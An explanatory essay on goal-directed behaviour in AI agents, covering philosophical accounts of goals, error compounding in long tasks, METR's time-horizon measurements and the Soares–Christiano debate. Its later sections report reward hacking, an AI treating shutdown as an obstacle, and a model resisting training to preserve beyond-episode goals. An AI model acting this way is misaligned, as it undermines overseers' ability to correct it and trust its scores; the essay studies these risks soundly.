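# Goal-directed behaviour in AI models across many steps and environments

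## What does it mean to say that a trained model pursues a goal?

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about some outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles, so an observer who knows the outcome can predict much of what happens next. People and most animals behave this way. Researchers now ask how far AI systems do too, because language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) no longer only reply to prompts. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that newer ones browse the web, write and run code, and carry out whole projects. What such a system does depends on its goal as well as its skill. In Levine's example, the same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb.

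Three claims about a trained model are easily confused. The first is that it is good at long tasks. The second is that it pursues a goal given in its prompt. The third, and strongest, is that it pursues the same goal across settings, whatever the prompt. Either of the first two could be true of a model without the third being true.

The standard example in this field is a mouse looking for cheese. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, with the cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves. If it moves towards the cheese in both cases, most people would say that it is trying to get the cheese. It is harder to explain what that description adds to a list of the mouse's movements.

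### Agents, policies and episodes

The mouse is an agent, a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts on it. Its environment is everything it can observe and change, here the grid, the walls and the cheese. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose an action in each situation. Levine writes the policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. A mouse that steps towards the cheese only four times in five still has a policy.

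Reinforcement learning, the main method for training agents, adjusts a policy by trial and scoring. One run of a task is an episode, and the score is the reward. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example in Craftax, a survival game, where each episode has one selected goal. The learner receives a reward of 1 at the step where it achieves that goal and 0 at every other step, however much progress it makes. Success ends the episode and resets the world. The learner loses its inventory, location and health, and only the changes to its policy persist. So if such training produces anything like a lasting goal, that goal must be in the policy.

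A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program shows the model the current situation, treats its output as an action, carries that out and shows the model the result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, in this way. The model was shown a maze drawn in text characters and asked for one move at a time (up, down, left or right) until it reached the goal square or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest path. Coding agents run in the same kind of loop, but with an editor, a file system and a browser instead of the four moves. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein describe how these agents split an objective into subgoals, write and debug code across several files, run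 tests and try again when a plan fails.

### Reward, instruction, goal and ability

Suppose that training gives a simulated mouse a reward of 1 whenever it touches the cheese, which is always in the top right corner during training. The trained mouse runs to the top right corner. Is the cheese its goal? In everyday use, "its goal" can mean several things, and in this case they can differ.

The reward is a number that the training process assigns. It shaped the mouse's policy, but it may be absent once training ends. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a notation for goals. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, since different sets of numbers can encode the same preferences. Abel and colleagues had earlier proved that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward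 can reproduce if it depends only on the latest state. Designers may therefore be unable to express what they want with such a reward. Even when they can, the agent may not adopt it as its goal. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward afterwards, especially once its surroundings change. The simulated mouse gets full reward whether it learned to head for the cheese or for the corner, so its trainers cannot tell from the score which it learned.

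The instruction is the wording in a prompt, such as "get the cheese". It is part of what a language model observes, and the policy determines how far the model acts on it. Arghal and colleagues told their model to reach a goal square in a maze that also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the square in 98.9% of runs but collected the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. An observer who knew only the instruction would not have predicted those detours.

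To find the goal that best predicts behaviour, an observer has to watch the agent in many situations. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, points out that a car that once travels from one address to another need not be a self-driving car. We can say it was heading to the second address only if it arrives there from arbitrary starting points and through varying traffic. On this account, the sign of a goal is that many initial states lead to few final ones. For the mouse, that means starting it from every square, blocking its usual corridor and, most importantly, moving the cheese out of the corner.

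Pursuing a goal is also different from being able to reach it. A mouse that never reaches the cheese may not want it, or may be unable to find the way. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the extreme example of a stone that craves cheese. Because the stone cannot move, a perfect strategy and a random one look the same, and its behaviour cannot reveal the craving. The paper also describes a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it steps, so reaching the hole tells us nothing about the mouse's goal. Arghal and colleagues faced a similar problem with real models. They let their model see the entire maze partly because language models, including leading ones, backtracked needlessly when they saw only part of it, and the researchers could not then distinguish poor navigation from weak pursuit of the goal.

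### The memorised route and the thermostat

A mouse that has learned "left, left, right" by rote reaches the cheese just as reliably as a cheese-seeking mouse if both start from the usual place. Psychologists tell the two apart by changing the outcome. In an experiment Abel and Ho describe, researchers move the water in a maze to a new spot. If a rat stops running to the old spot after very little new experience, they count this as evidence of a goal. If it keeps running there, they attribute the behaviour to habit. Abel and Ho's explanation is that an animal can combine a goal with a new fact about the world and act on it at once, while a habit has to be retrained.

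A thermostat is harder to rule out as goal-directed, because it reaches the same end from many starting points, bringing a room to 20 degrees from almost any temperature. To show that it isn't, Levine connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each drop in temperature then switches on more cooling, which makes the room colder still. The thermostat holds its temperature only as long as the machinery around it stays the same, whereas a mouse whose usual corridor now leads away from the cheese can try another.

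Levine recounts a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose nearly the best action across a wide family of such rewirings, when they know which one is in force. Under the theorem's assumptions, an observer who knows what counts as success for such an agent can work out from its choices an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. The theorem covers only simple decisions, without long chains of consequences, and it leaves open whether the agent stores such a model internally. It still gives a reason to use varied tests, because rote learning is unlikely to get through them.

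### Goals as predictions and goals as causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when we may ascribe a goal. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can work from its physical make-up, from what its maker designed it to do, or from what Dennett calls the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. With the mouse, we can predict that it will turn towards the cheese without knowing anything about its neurons. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

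Dennett answers the objection that the intentional stance would ascribe goals to everything. A lectern behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is, but he argues that ascribing this desire doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the desire to match. He does accept the thermostat, as the most minimal case. Hardly anything about it concerns heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. If it had more senses and more ways to act, fewer other jobs would suit it, until it made sense to say that its states were about the room it is in. Dennett sees "no magic moment" between thermostat and person when this becomes true.

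Another objection is that, on this view, goals exist only for observers who don't know enough to do the physics. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order. He argues that they would still miss something real, because countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it predicts behaviour well is a matter of fact.

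Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter requirement for attributing goals, which he called the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, one stimulus and one movement cover all the facts, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Saying that an animal wants food is useful when it gets food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and these episodes have nothing in common except that each offered a way to get food. The cheese-seeking mouse meets this condition, but the memorised route and the thermostat don't, because a simple rule linking input to output describes them completely. The condition can also be met to different degrees, and it suits AI models well because experimenters can use it to decide what to vary.

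On the rival view, usually called representationalism, a mouse wants the cheese only if it has an internal state that represents getting the cheese and helps cause its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a definition along these lines. Successful prediction is not enough on this view, because a mouse that reached the cheese from every square would still lack the goal if it had no such state. Researchers can test for the goal by finding the candidate state, altering it and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match, which is far easier in a neural network than in a brain. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter requirement. It ties agency to persistent internal state that the surroundings do not fully specify, and suggests that an artificial system might have to learn from the physical world to acquire it.

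Dennett thought that such internal states probably exist in some form, but insisted that this was a separate empirical claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour remained. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, treating the usefulness of ascribing agency as good evidence of real agency but not as its definition. This is probably the most workable position for AI research, because it counts behavioural tests as evidence while allowing evidence about the model's internals to overturn their conclusions.

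Both accounts are harder to apply to language models. With animals, we can guess the drives (food, safety, mates) and infer beliefs from actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model, we are often unsure of both goals and beliefs. If we were that unsure about a mouse, we couldn't tell from one turn away from the cheese whether it didn't want the cheese or thought it was elsewhere.

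Models are also unstable, in that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to models. It makes such ascriptions less useful for predicting behaviour, and it equally weakens the claim that some inner state steadily guides behaviour. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all of these behaviours. The two replies lead to different predictions about behaviour in a new setting, so experiments can help decide between them.

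*AI Wellbeing* argues that when an agent keeps written notes, an English sentence in its memory has a meaning and directly shapes what the agent does, as representationalists require. This is a fair argument that the agent has the goal written in its notes, but it doesn't show that the model would still have that goal in a task it started without them.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always describe the goal more finely. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. The example supports the weaker conclusion that the observer chooses which candidate goals to compare and in which settings. If the cheese is swapped for another piece, whether the mouse still comes depends on the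 mouse, however the observer describes its goal. A claim about a goal is therefore only as reliable as the range of settings used to test it.

### What "emergent" means

Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until its scores improve. Nobody writes in a rule such as "if the corridor is blocked, try another", and a tendency to look for another way round may or may not result. A pattern of behaviour is emergent, in the sense used here, if training produced it without anyone specifying it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of GPT-3, an early large language model, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt although its training had not explicitly aimed at this. An emergent pattern can also be unwanted, as it would be if the simulated mouse learned to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

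Saying that a model has a goal does not imply that it is conscious. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that one can ascribe beliefs and desires even to very simple creatures, without supposing that they are sentient or intelligent, because those beliefs and desires explain their behaviour well. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds it plausible that even a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense. He prefers "goal" to "desire" for AI systems partly because it avoids the dispute over whether they have minds.

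The word also applies when a pattern that nobody specified forms in stages, although some writers reserve it for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Goldstein and Levinstein recount an experiment in which a small network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Over about 10,000 passes through the data it developed a general method, and then it lost the memorised answers.

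## How does pursuing a goal over many steps differ from solving separate problems?

A network trained on modular addition works out each sum from scratch, so a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. Many tests of language models are also lists of separately marked questions, and adding more questions doesn't turn them into long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation nonprofit METR counts a thousand hour-long maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once without talking to each other. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

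Pursuing a goal over many steps differs from solving separate problems in four ways. Later steps build on earlier ones, so mistakes carry forward. The agent has to recover when something unexpected happens. It has to respect the requirements of the whole job while working on one part, and it has to keep pursuing the same goal when its tools and surroundings change.

### Mistakes carry forward

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting two right is 0.99 × 0.99, and its chance of getting 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Given 100 separate problems, the same agent would get about 99 right.

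In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of completing H steps is pᴴ, and setting this equal to s gives H = ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, an accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps and an accuracy of 99.9% allows 693. That improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but it allows a task ten times as long.

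The formula treats accuracy as constant, so the researchers checked whether it was. They gave language models a dictionary that paired many five-letter words with numbers. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Every model except the smallest in each of the two families tested got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per step would produce that result, but the model had started close to 100%, so its accuracy fell as the runs went on.

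Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text the models had to read. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. A model seems to make more mistakes when the text it reads contains its earlier ones, perhaps because it was trained to produce text that fits what came before. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected. They also completed many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 in 2025, while DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, failed at four.

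### Recovering from surprises

The 37% figure also depends on the agent never repairing an error. If the agent instead catches and fixes nine in ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, the same as if its error rate had been cut tenfold. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

That calculation assumes that every repair takes no extra effort and fully fixes the problem, which is too optimistic. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a study by AutoLab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, describes how a robot can recover from a failed grasp but end up holding the object at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly later. A system that decides to try again must also determine how the next attempt should differ from the last.

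The same researchers measured how much this matters on two filter-handling steps performed by a real robot making pour-over coffee, a job of about four minutes. The robot's ordinary control policy simply tried again after a failure, and it completed the two steps in 14 and 8 of 100 trials. When the researchers added a small network that adjusts the robot's movements based on what has just happened, those counts rose to 94 and 82. The robot and the goal were the same, so the gain came from using the failed attempt as information about what to do next. Someone answering separate questions rarely needs this ability, because failing one question doesn't make the next one harder.

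### The goal loop

It is harder to write a formula for how an agent keeps following the requirements of a whole job. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe this with a "goal loop" in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. The agent sets a target, acts, updates its picture of the situation and checks that picture against the target. If the two match, it leaves the loop and returns to the larger task. If they don't, it uses the updated picture to choose its next action. The researchers call this picture the working state and distinguish it from the actual state of the environment, because the agent can be wrong. Opening a file or running a test counts as an action even if it changes nothing outside the agent, because it changes what the agent knows.

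Ritchie and colleagues compare this idea with a cycle of testing and operating that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues described in 1960. A thermostat runs a loop of roughly this kind, but it can't set itself a new target as a step towards the original one. An agent with a large task has to set such targets repeatedly, so its loops contain smaller loops.

Their main illustration is the office job of reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent can't do this in a single action. It has to find the contracts and the finance department's workbook, then look up the budget target and the notice periods for cancelling. It lists the active subscriptions, collects usage data from each product's dashboard and converts monthly and annual prices to a common basis. Next it compares spending with use and investigates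 odd cases, such as a product that few people open but that supports an important connection between systems. It can write its recommendation only after these steps. Each step is a loop, and most divide into smaller loops. For one real office task that a model completed, the researchers reconstructed the whole tree of loops. It had 53 loops, nested up to ten levels deep, although the model made only 42 tool calls.

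The agent needs four abilities to get through such a tree, and the subscription review shows how each can fail.

Goal formation is the ability to choose the right next target, given the larger objective and what the agent knows so far. For example, an agent might be working on a contract review that is about a deadline next week, when an annual contract renews automatically. Converting every contract to a monthly cost is a sensible way to compare prices, but it hides that deadline.

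State construction means gathering the relevant facts, combining them and retaining them. Suppose the agent notices during a subtask that most of one product's activity comes from service accounts, which are logins that other software uses. If it then copies only the human logins into its comparison for the main task, it loses that fact and a heavily used product looks idle.

Goal stability is the ability to hold on to higher-level requirements while working on subtasks. For example, an agent that needs to close a gap in a company's budget might cancel a cheap product that hardly anyone uses. This saves money, so the subtask succeeds, but another product that the company is keeping relied on the cancelled one and stops working properly. Someone would notice the error only by looking beyond the subtask and checking whether the company's software still works. Separate problems can't go wrong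 in this way, because solving one correctly never interferes with another.

Ritchie and colleagues found a case in which a model planning a student's courses noted that every course had to be at second-year level and correctly identified one that broke the rule. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, the model chose that course and stated that the whole plan complied. It had understood the requirement, but a local problem led it to disregard it. Goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal of a whole run, is a related failure on a larger scale.

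The remaining ability is verification, which means working out what evidence would show that the target has been reached and then getting it. For example, a list of subscriptions taken from the finance workbook can be consistent and still leave out everything that employees bought on individual cards. Rereading the list won't reveal the gap, so the agent has to compare it with something outside the workbook, such as expense claims.

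These categories overlap. An agent that forgets about the service accounts could have caught its mistake by checking, so one bad recommendation may count as a failure of either state construction or verification. The researchers identified the four abilities by reading pairs of failed and successful runs, which takes judgement, and they inferred the loops from a model's written reasoning, tool calls and edits. They don't claim that the model contains a list of goals or a component that compares those goals with the facts, so the loop is best understood as a way to locate where a long task went wrong.

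### When tools and surroundings change

The subscription review also shows why a fixed routine is not enough. One dashboard exports its usage figures with a single click, and another has no export. The goal is to get comparable figures for every product, which takes different actions on each dashboard. A rehearsed series of clicks would fail at the second dashboard, just as a memorised route fails a mouse whose cheese has moved. Some of the skill seems not to depend on particular tools, since a model that Ritchie and colleagues trained only on office tasks also became better at repairing software.

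Robots offer a harder test because small physical differences can affect their performance. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that on 50 short two-handed tasks, changes to background, clutter, lighting, table height and wording barely lowered its action model's success rate, from 94.3% to 93.7% of episodes. Success rates were much lower on BEHAVIOR 2026, a simulated benchmark of 100 household tasks with ten instances of each, where episodes averaged more than eight simulated minutes. A single trained model completed 27.2% of the 1,000 episodes. Selecting a model and settings for each task raised this to 40.6%, so a good part of the system's breadth came from matching models to tasks in advance. Adding a language model that monitored progress and diagnosed failures raised the rate to 45.4%.

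This full system completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once, but only 11 in all ten instances. If every task had had the same 45.4% chance of success, the system would have completed nearly all 100 at least once and almost certainly none in all ten instances. The tasks therefore differed greatly in difficulty for the robot, and not always in ways a person would expect. It cooked hot dogs in all ten instances, cooked bacon in two and never made a pizza. It completed each of the remaining 77 tasks in some instances and failed in others.

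Partial scores help explain those failures. The benchmark breaks each task's end state into separate conditions, and on average the system met 64% of them, well above its rate of complete success. When storing food, it met 84% of the conditions but finished the task only once in ten attempts. It met 55% of the conditions for boxing up books and never finished. The system would look fairly competent at both tasks if each condition were marked separately, but it rarely met all of them in the same episode.

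These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The researchers selected the records from batches of evaluation runs, and the success rate on the benchmark's official hidden set was 32%. They attribute the lower result largely to a memory limit, which forced them to replace the monitoring model with one less than a tenth of its size. But the memory limit may not explain the whole drop, because the action model on its own also scored lower on the hidden set, at 31%, than on the public set, where it scored 41% when they could choose a model for each task. The gap between partial and complete success still appears in both sets.

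### Measuring the length of a task

Counting steps is an awkward way to compare long tasks because a step might be one addition, one tool call or one second of robot movement. Kwa and colleagues (2025), at METR, proposed measuring a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time.

The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR obtained its figures before its latest update. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. It typically had about four professionals attempt each task against the clock and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it could not get valid timings this way and used an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempted the same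 tasks several times. METR fitted a curve to the results of each model:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a person. The number α reflects the model's ability on very short tasks, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When P is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). METR calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve.

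According to METR (2026), the time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's plot before its November 2026 update. METR had considered any measurement above 16 hours on its old tasks unreliable. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

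METR explains that a horizon of 16 hours describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model works without help, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who were new to the material, so an employee who knows the project might need far less time. The measured tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's update included some work that calls for judgement, and the results on that work were weaker. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

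A model's chance of success varies widely between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an even chance of success, all six would succeed on only one task in 64. So the compounding of random slips, as in the 99% example, can't be the main reason GPT-5 failed at these lengths. Many of the tasks must have contained a particular obstacle that it could not get past on any attempt, and extra care at each step would not have helped with those.

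A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of half an hour, then climbed steadily. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. The speed of improvement is therefore better established than any one model's exact horizon, unless METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,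 which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

### Why a horizon does not reveal a goal

Every task in METR's collection states a goal in its instructions, and a program scores the result. The horizon therefore measures how often a model reaches goals that other people have set. A model that does whatever its prompt asks and a model that produces whatever it expects to score well would act the same way on most tasks and get the same scores.

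After each evaluation, METR searches the runs for reward hacks, in which a model obtains a passing score without doing the task as intended, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result. Without that review, a model that found a way to exploit the scoring program would appear to have a longer horizon. The review makes the horizon a better measure of ability, but it also removes from the score some of the behaviour that could best show whether a model is pursuing the task or just a passing score.

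A failed run is also hard to interpret, since the model may have been unable to finish or may have been working towards something else. The calculation also does not compare a model's behaviour across tasks. Each run starts afresh with its own instructions and contributes a success or a failure to the curve. A model could therefore have a very long horizon whether it took up a new goal with every prompt or used every task to serve a single goal of its own.

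## Does skill at long tasks imply that a model has goals of its own?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks that skill at long tasks and having goals are closely tied. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (Soares, 2023) responds to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and who asked when those who had predicted otherwise would change their minds. Soares replied that this was more or less the same fact as models being bad, at the time, at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels. He argued that as models got better at long tasks, they would behave more as if they wanted things.

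### From obstacles to wanting

The argument starts from the fact that any long task brings surprises, such as a bug in someone else's code or an experimental result that fits no hypothesis. Nobody can write a plan beforehand that covers them all. Soares imagines trying to do so for a programme of biological experiments, in a comment that readers quoted in the discussion of his post. Every possible result would need its own branch, with the follow-up experiments already chosen, and the planner would have to think through many surprising results that never happen. Even a game of chess has too many branches to write out. So the system has to keep working out what to do as results come in.

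A system that reliably finishes long tasks must keep pursuing the same outcome when it meets obstacles. If each obstacle sent it after a different target, it would seldom reach the original one. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome, in the behaviourist sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is going on inside it. We don't think an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, went to the pantry for apples and then plugged itself in.

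Most of this is hard to dispute, partly because so much of it is a matter of definition. Samengo's test for a goal identifies the same pattern, and an agent that repairs a program whatever the bug is will pass it. Soares calls the link between skill at long tasks and wanting almost tautological, and adds that wanting comes in degrees.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers some preliminary evidence that adaptability is correlated with skill at long tasks. The researchers built simple tests of abilities they thought such tasks depend on, including persistence and adaptability, and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems to fix. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. But newer models tend to improve at many things at once, so two tests can correlate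 strongly without one ability depending on the other.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its makers trained it on or its users asked for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends. Pursuing these used to help people pass on their genes, but birth control has weakened that link. If an AI system's goals were similarly mismatched, Soares warns, it might treat someone trying to shut it down as another obstacle.

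If this further claim were true, a model would have goals of its own, but the steps about obstacles don't support it. A system that always returned to the target in its prompt would handle the same surprises just as well.

### Whose goal is it?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, pressed this point in the discussion. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" It will suggest ways round obstacles, and with the right tools it will often achieve X. Christiano proposes testing whether it wants X by asking it about Y instead. If it works just as well towards Y, it is good at predicting the results of actions, and whoever writes the prompt controls what it "wants". People who argue that AI is dangerous usually assume that humans can't control this. Christiano therefore accused Soares of switching between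 two meanings of "want".

One reply used Soares's point that nobody can get the whole plan at once, so the system has to stay involved and choose one action after another. Another commenter answered that people can ask the model again at each step, and compared it to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them towards a long-term aim. If an AI were trained for a six-month project by having a person review each hour's actions and rate how promising they looked, it would probably learn to choose actions that the reviewer would rate highly. The project might still succeed, even though the AI never cared how it ended.

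If that is right, Soares's definition fits the employee and the manager together. For a language model agent, it fits the whole loop of model, prompt and program, and nothing may want the outcome once the program stops. The commenter accepted that this kind of supervision might greatly reduce performance. The comparison would also fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people or from how engineers arranged the loop. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since 2023, so the comparison may not hold for current agents.

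A defender of Soares replied that a goal supplied by a prompt is still a goal, and that whether people can see and control it is a separate question. By then the two sides nearly agreed about the models of the time, which seemed to have no stable preferences unless a prompt or program supplied them. They disagreed about what would change this. Christiano thought that a system that earned high reward in a wide variety of contexts would be particularly likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably accompanied it. On that view, the variety of a model's training matters more than the length of its tasks. Later experiments on reward-seeking are directly relevant to this view.

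One participant predicted that AI systems would manage tasks such as writing a book with foreshadowing without having any general goal that held across situations. The participant gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with novels picked at random from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the participant thought it 85% likely that systems as "tool-like" as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do it. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure how tool-like a system is. The objection is fair, because a good novel shows only that a model can write one, and learning about the model's goals requires seeing what it does when the request changes.

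### Why a trained goal might spread

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give reasons to expect that training will produce goals that extend far beyond the training tasks. They call a goal broadly scoped if it applies over long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They say a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how much existing models do this, but expect it to become much more common because planning uses limited data efficiently and helps when early actions have consequences much later.

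Ngo and colleagues doubt that a model trained on short, narrow tasks would learn a short, narrow goal, mainly because large networks learn general concepts and would probably form their goals out of them. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to follow instructions in English, and it followed them in French too. It had apparently learned something about obedience that didn't depend on the language. Training may also produce a less restricted goal if the network can represent it more easily, as might be true of "follow instructions" compared with "follow instructions in English". Developers may also train models directly on broad tasks, such as scientific research or running a large organisation.

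Ngo and colleagues compare this with how people seek approval. We grow up wanting the approval of those around us, as our ancestors did. Given the chance, many people seek it from huge numbers of strangers or even later generations, using means such as social media that didn't exist when the drive evolved.

The comparison shows that a goal can extend in this way, but it is weaker evidence that goals usually do, since many people are content with the approval of family and friends. The argument from simplicity is also uncertain. A restriction that takes extra words to state may add no complexity for a network if everything the network learned about obeying was tied to that restriction from the start. The French result is evidence against this in the case of language, but researchers would have to check separately whether a goal also extends to longer times or larger scales.

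Even if a goal spreads, it may be the wrong one. Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn goals that consistently accompany reward in training, and several goals may do so. They describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a simulated agent earned reward by opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so every extra key was useful. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which it couldn't use. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from incompetence in an unfamiliar setting. They suggest that, on a larger scale, training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself because so many tasks require them.

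### Goals that outlast the episode

Time is the limit that matters most for long tasks. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "episode" in a special sense, to mean the period after an action beyond which training does not penalise a model for ignoring the consequences. This period is often one run of a task, but it need not be. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The model could learn to want coins in those ten minutes or over all time. If it never has a chance to give up coins in those ten minutes for more afterwards, both goals may earn the same reward. Carlsmith calls wanting coins over all time a beyond-episode goal.

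One reason to expect such goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. If trainers give a model five minutes for each maths problem, it may still care after the five minutes whether someone solves the problem. Carlsmith adds that a model might measure time in words produced or steps taken, and a limit in those units need not match one in calendar time. But training doesn't directly push a model to care about later consequences, and penalises it if caring about them reduces its reward. For example, the maths model would lose reward if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century.

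Trainers can test for this by offering the coin-collecting model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it if it accepts. Carlsmith thinks this could often remove beyond-episode goals while a model doesn't yet understand how its training works. Once it understands, a model that wanted coins over all time might refuse the trade to keep training from changing its goal, and it would then behave exactly like a model that cared only about the ten minutes.

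Trainers may also be wrong about where an episode ends. Carlsmith recounts experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take a reward of 1 each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. The researchers treated each day as a separate episode. Simple agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, learned to take the 1. But under some settings, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, produced agents that gave the 10 away almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. So scoring each episode separately does not guarantee that training will favour agents that ignore what happens afterwards.

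Frequent feedback doesn't guarantee short-term goals either. A company might reward a model today for actions that seem likely to raise the company's profits years from now. The model might learn only to impress its raters, but Carlsmith points out that if they judge well enough, it might score highest by aiming at long-term profit.

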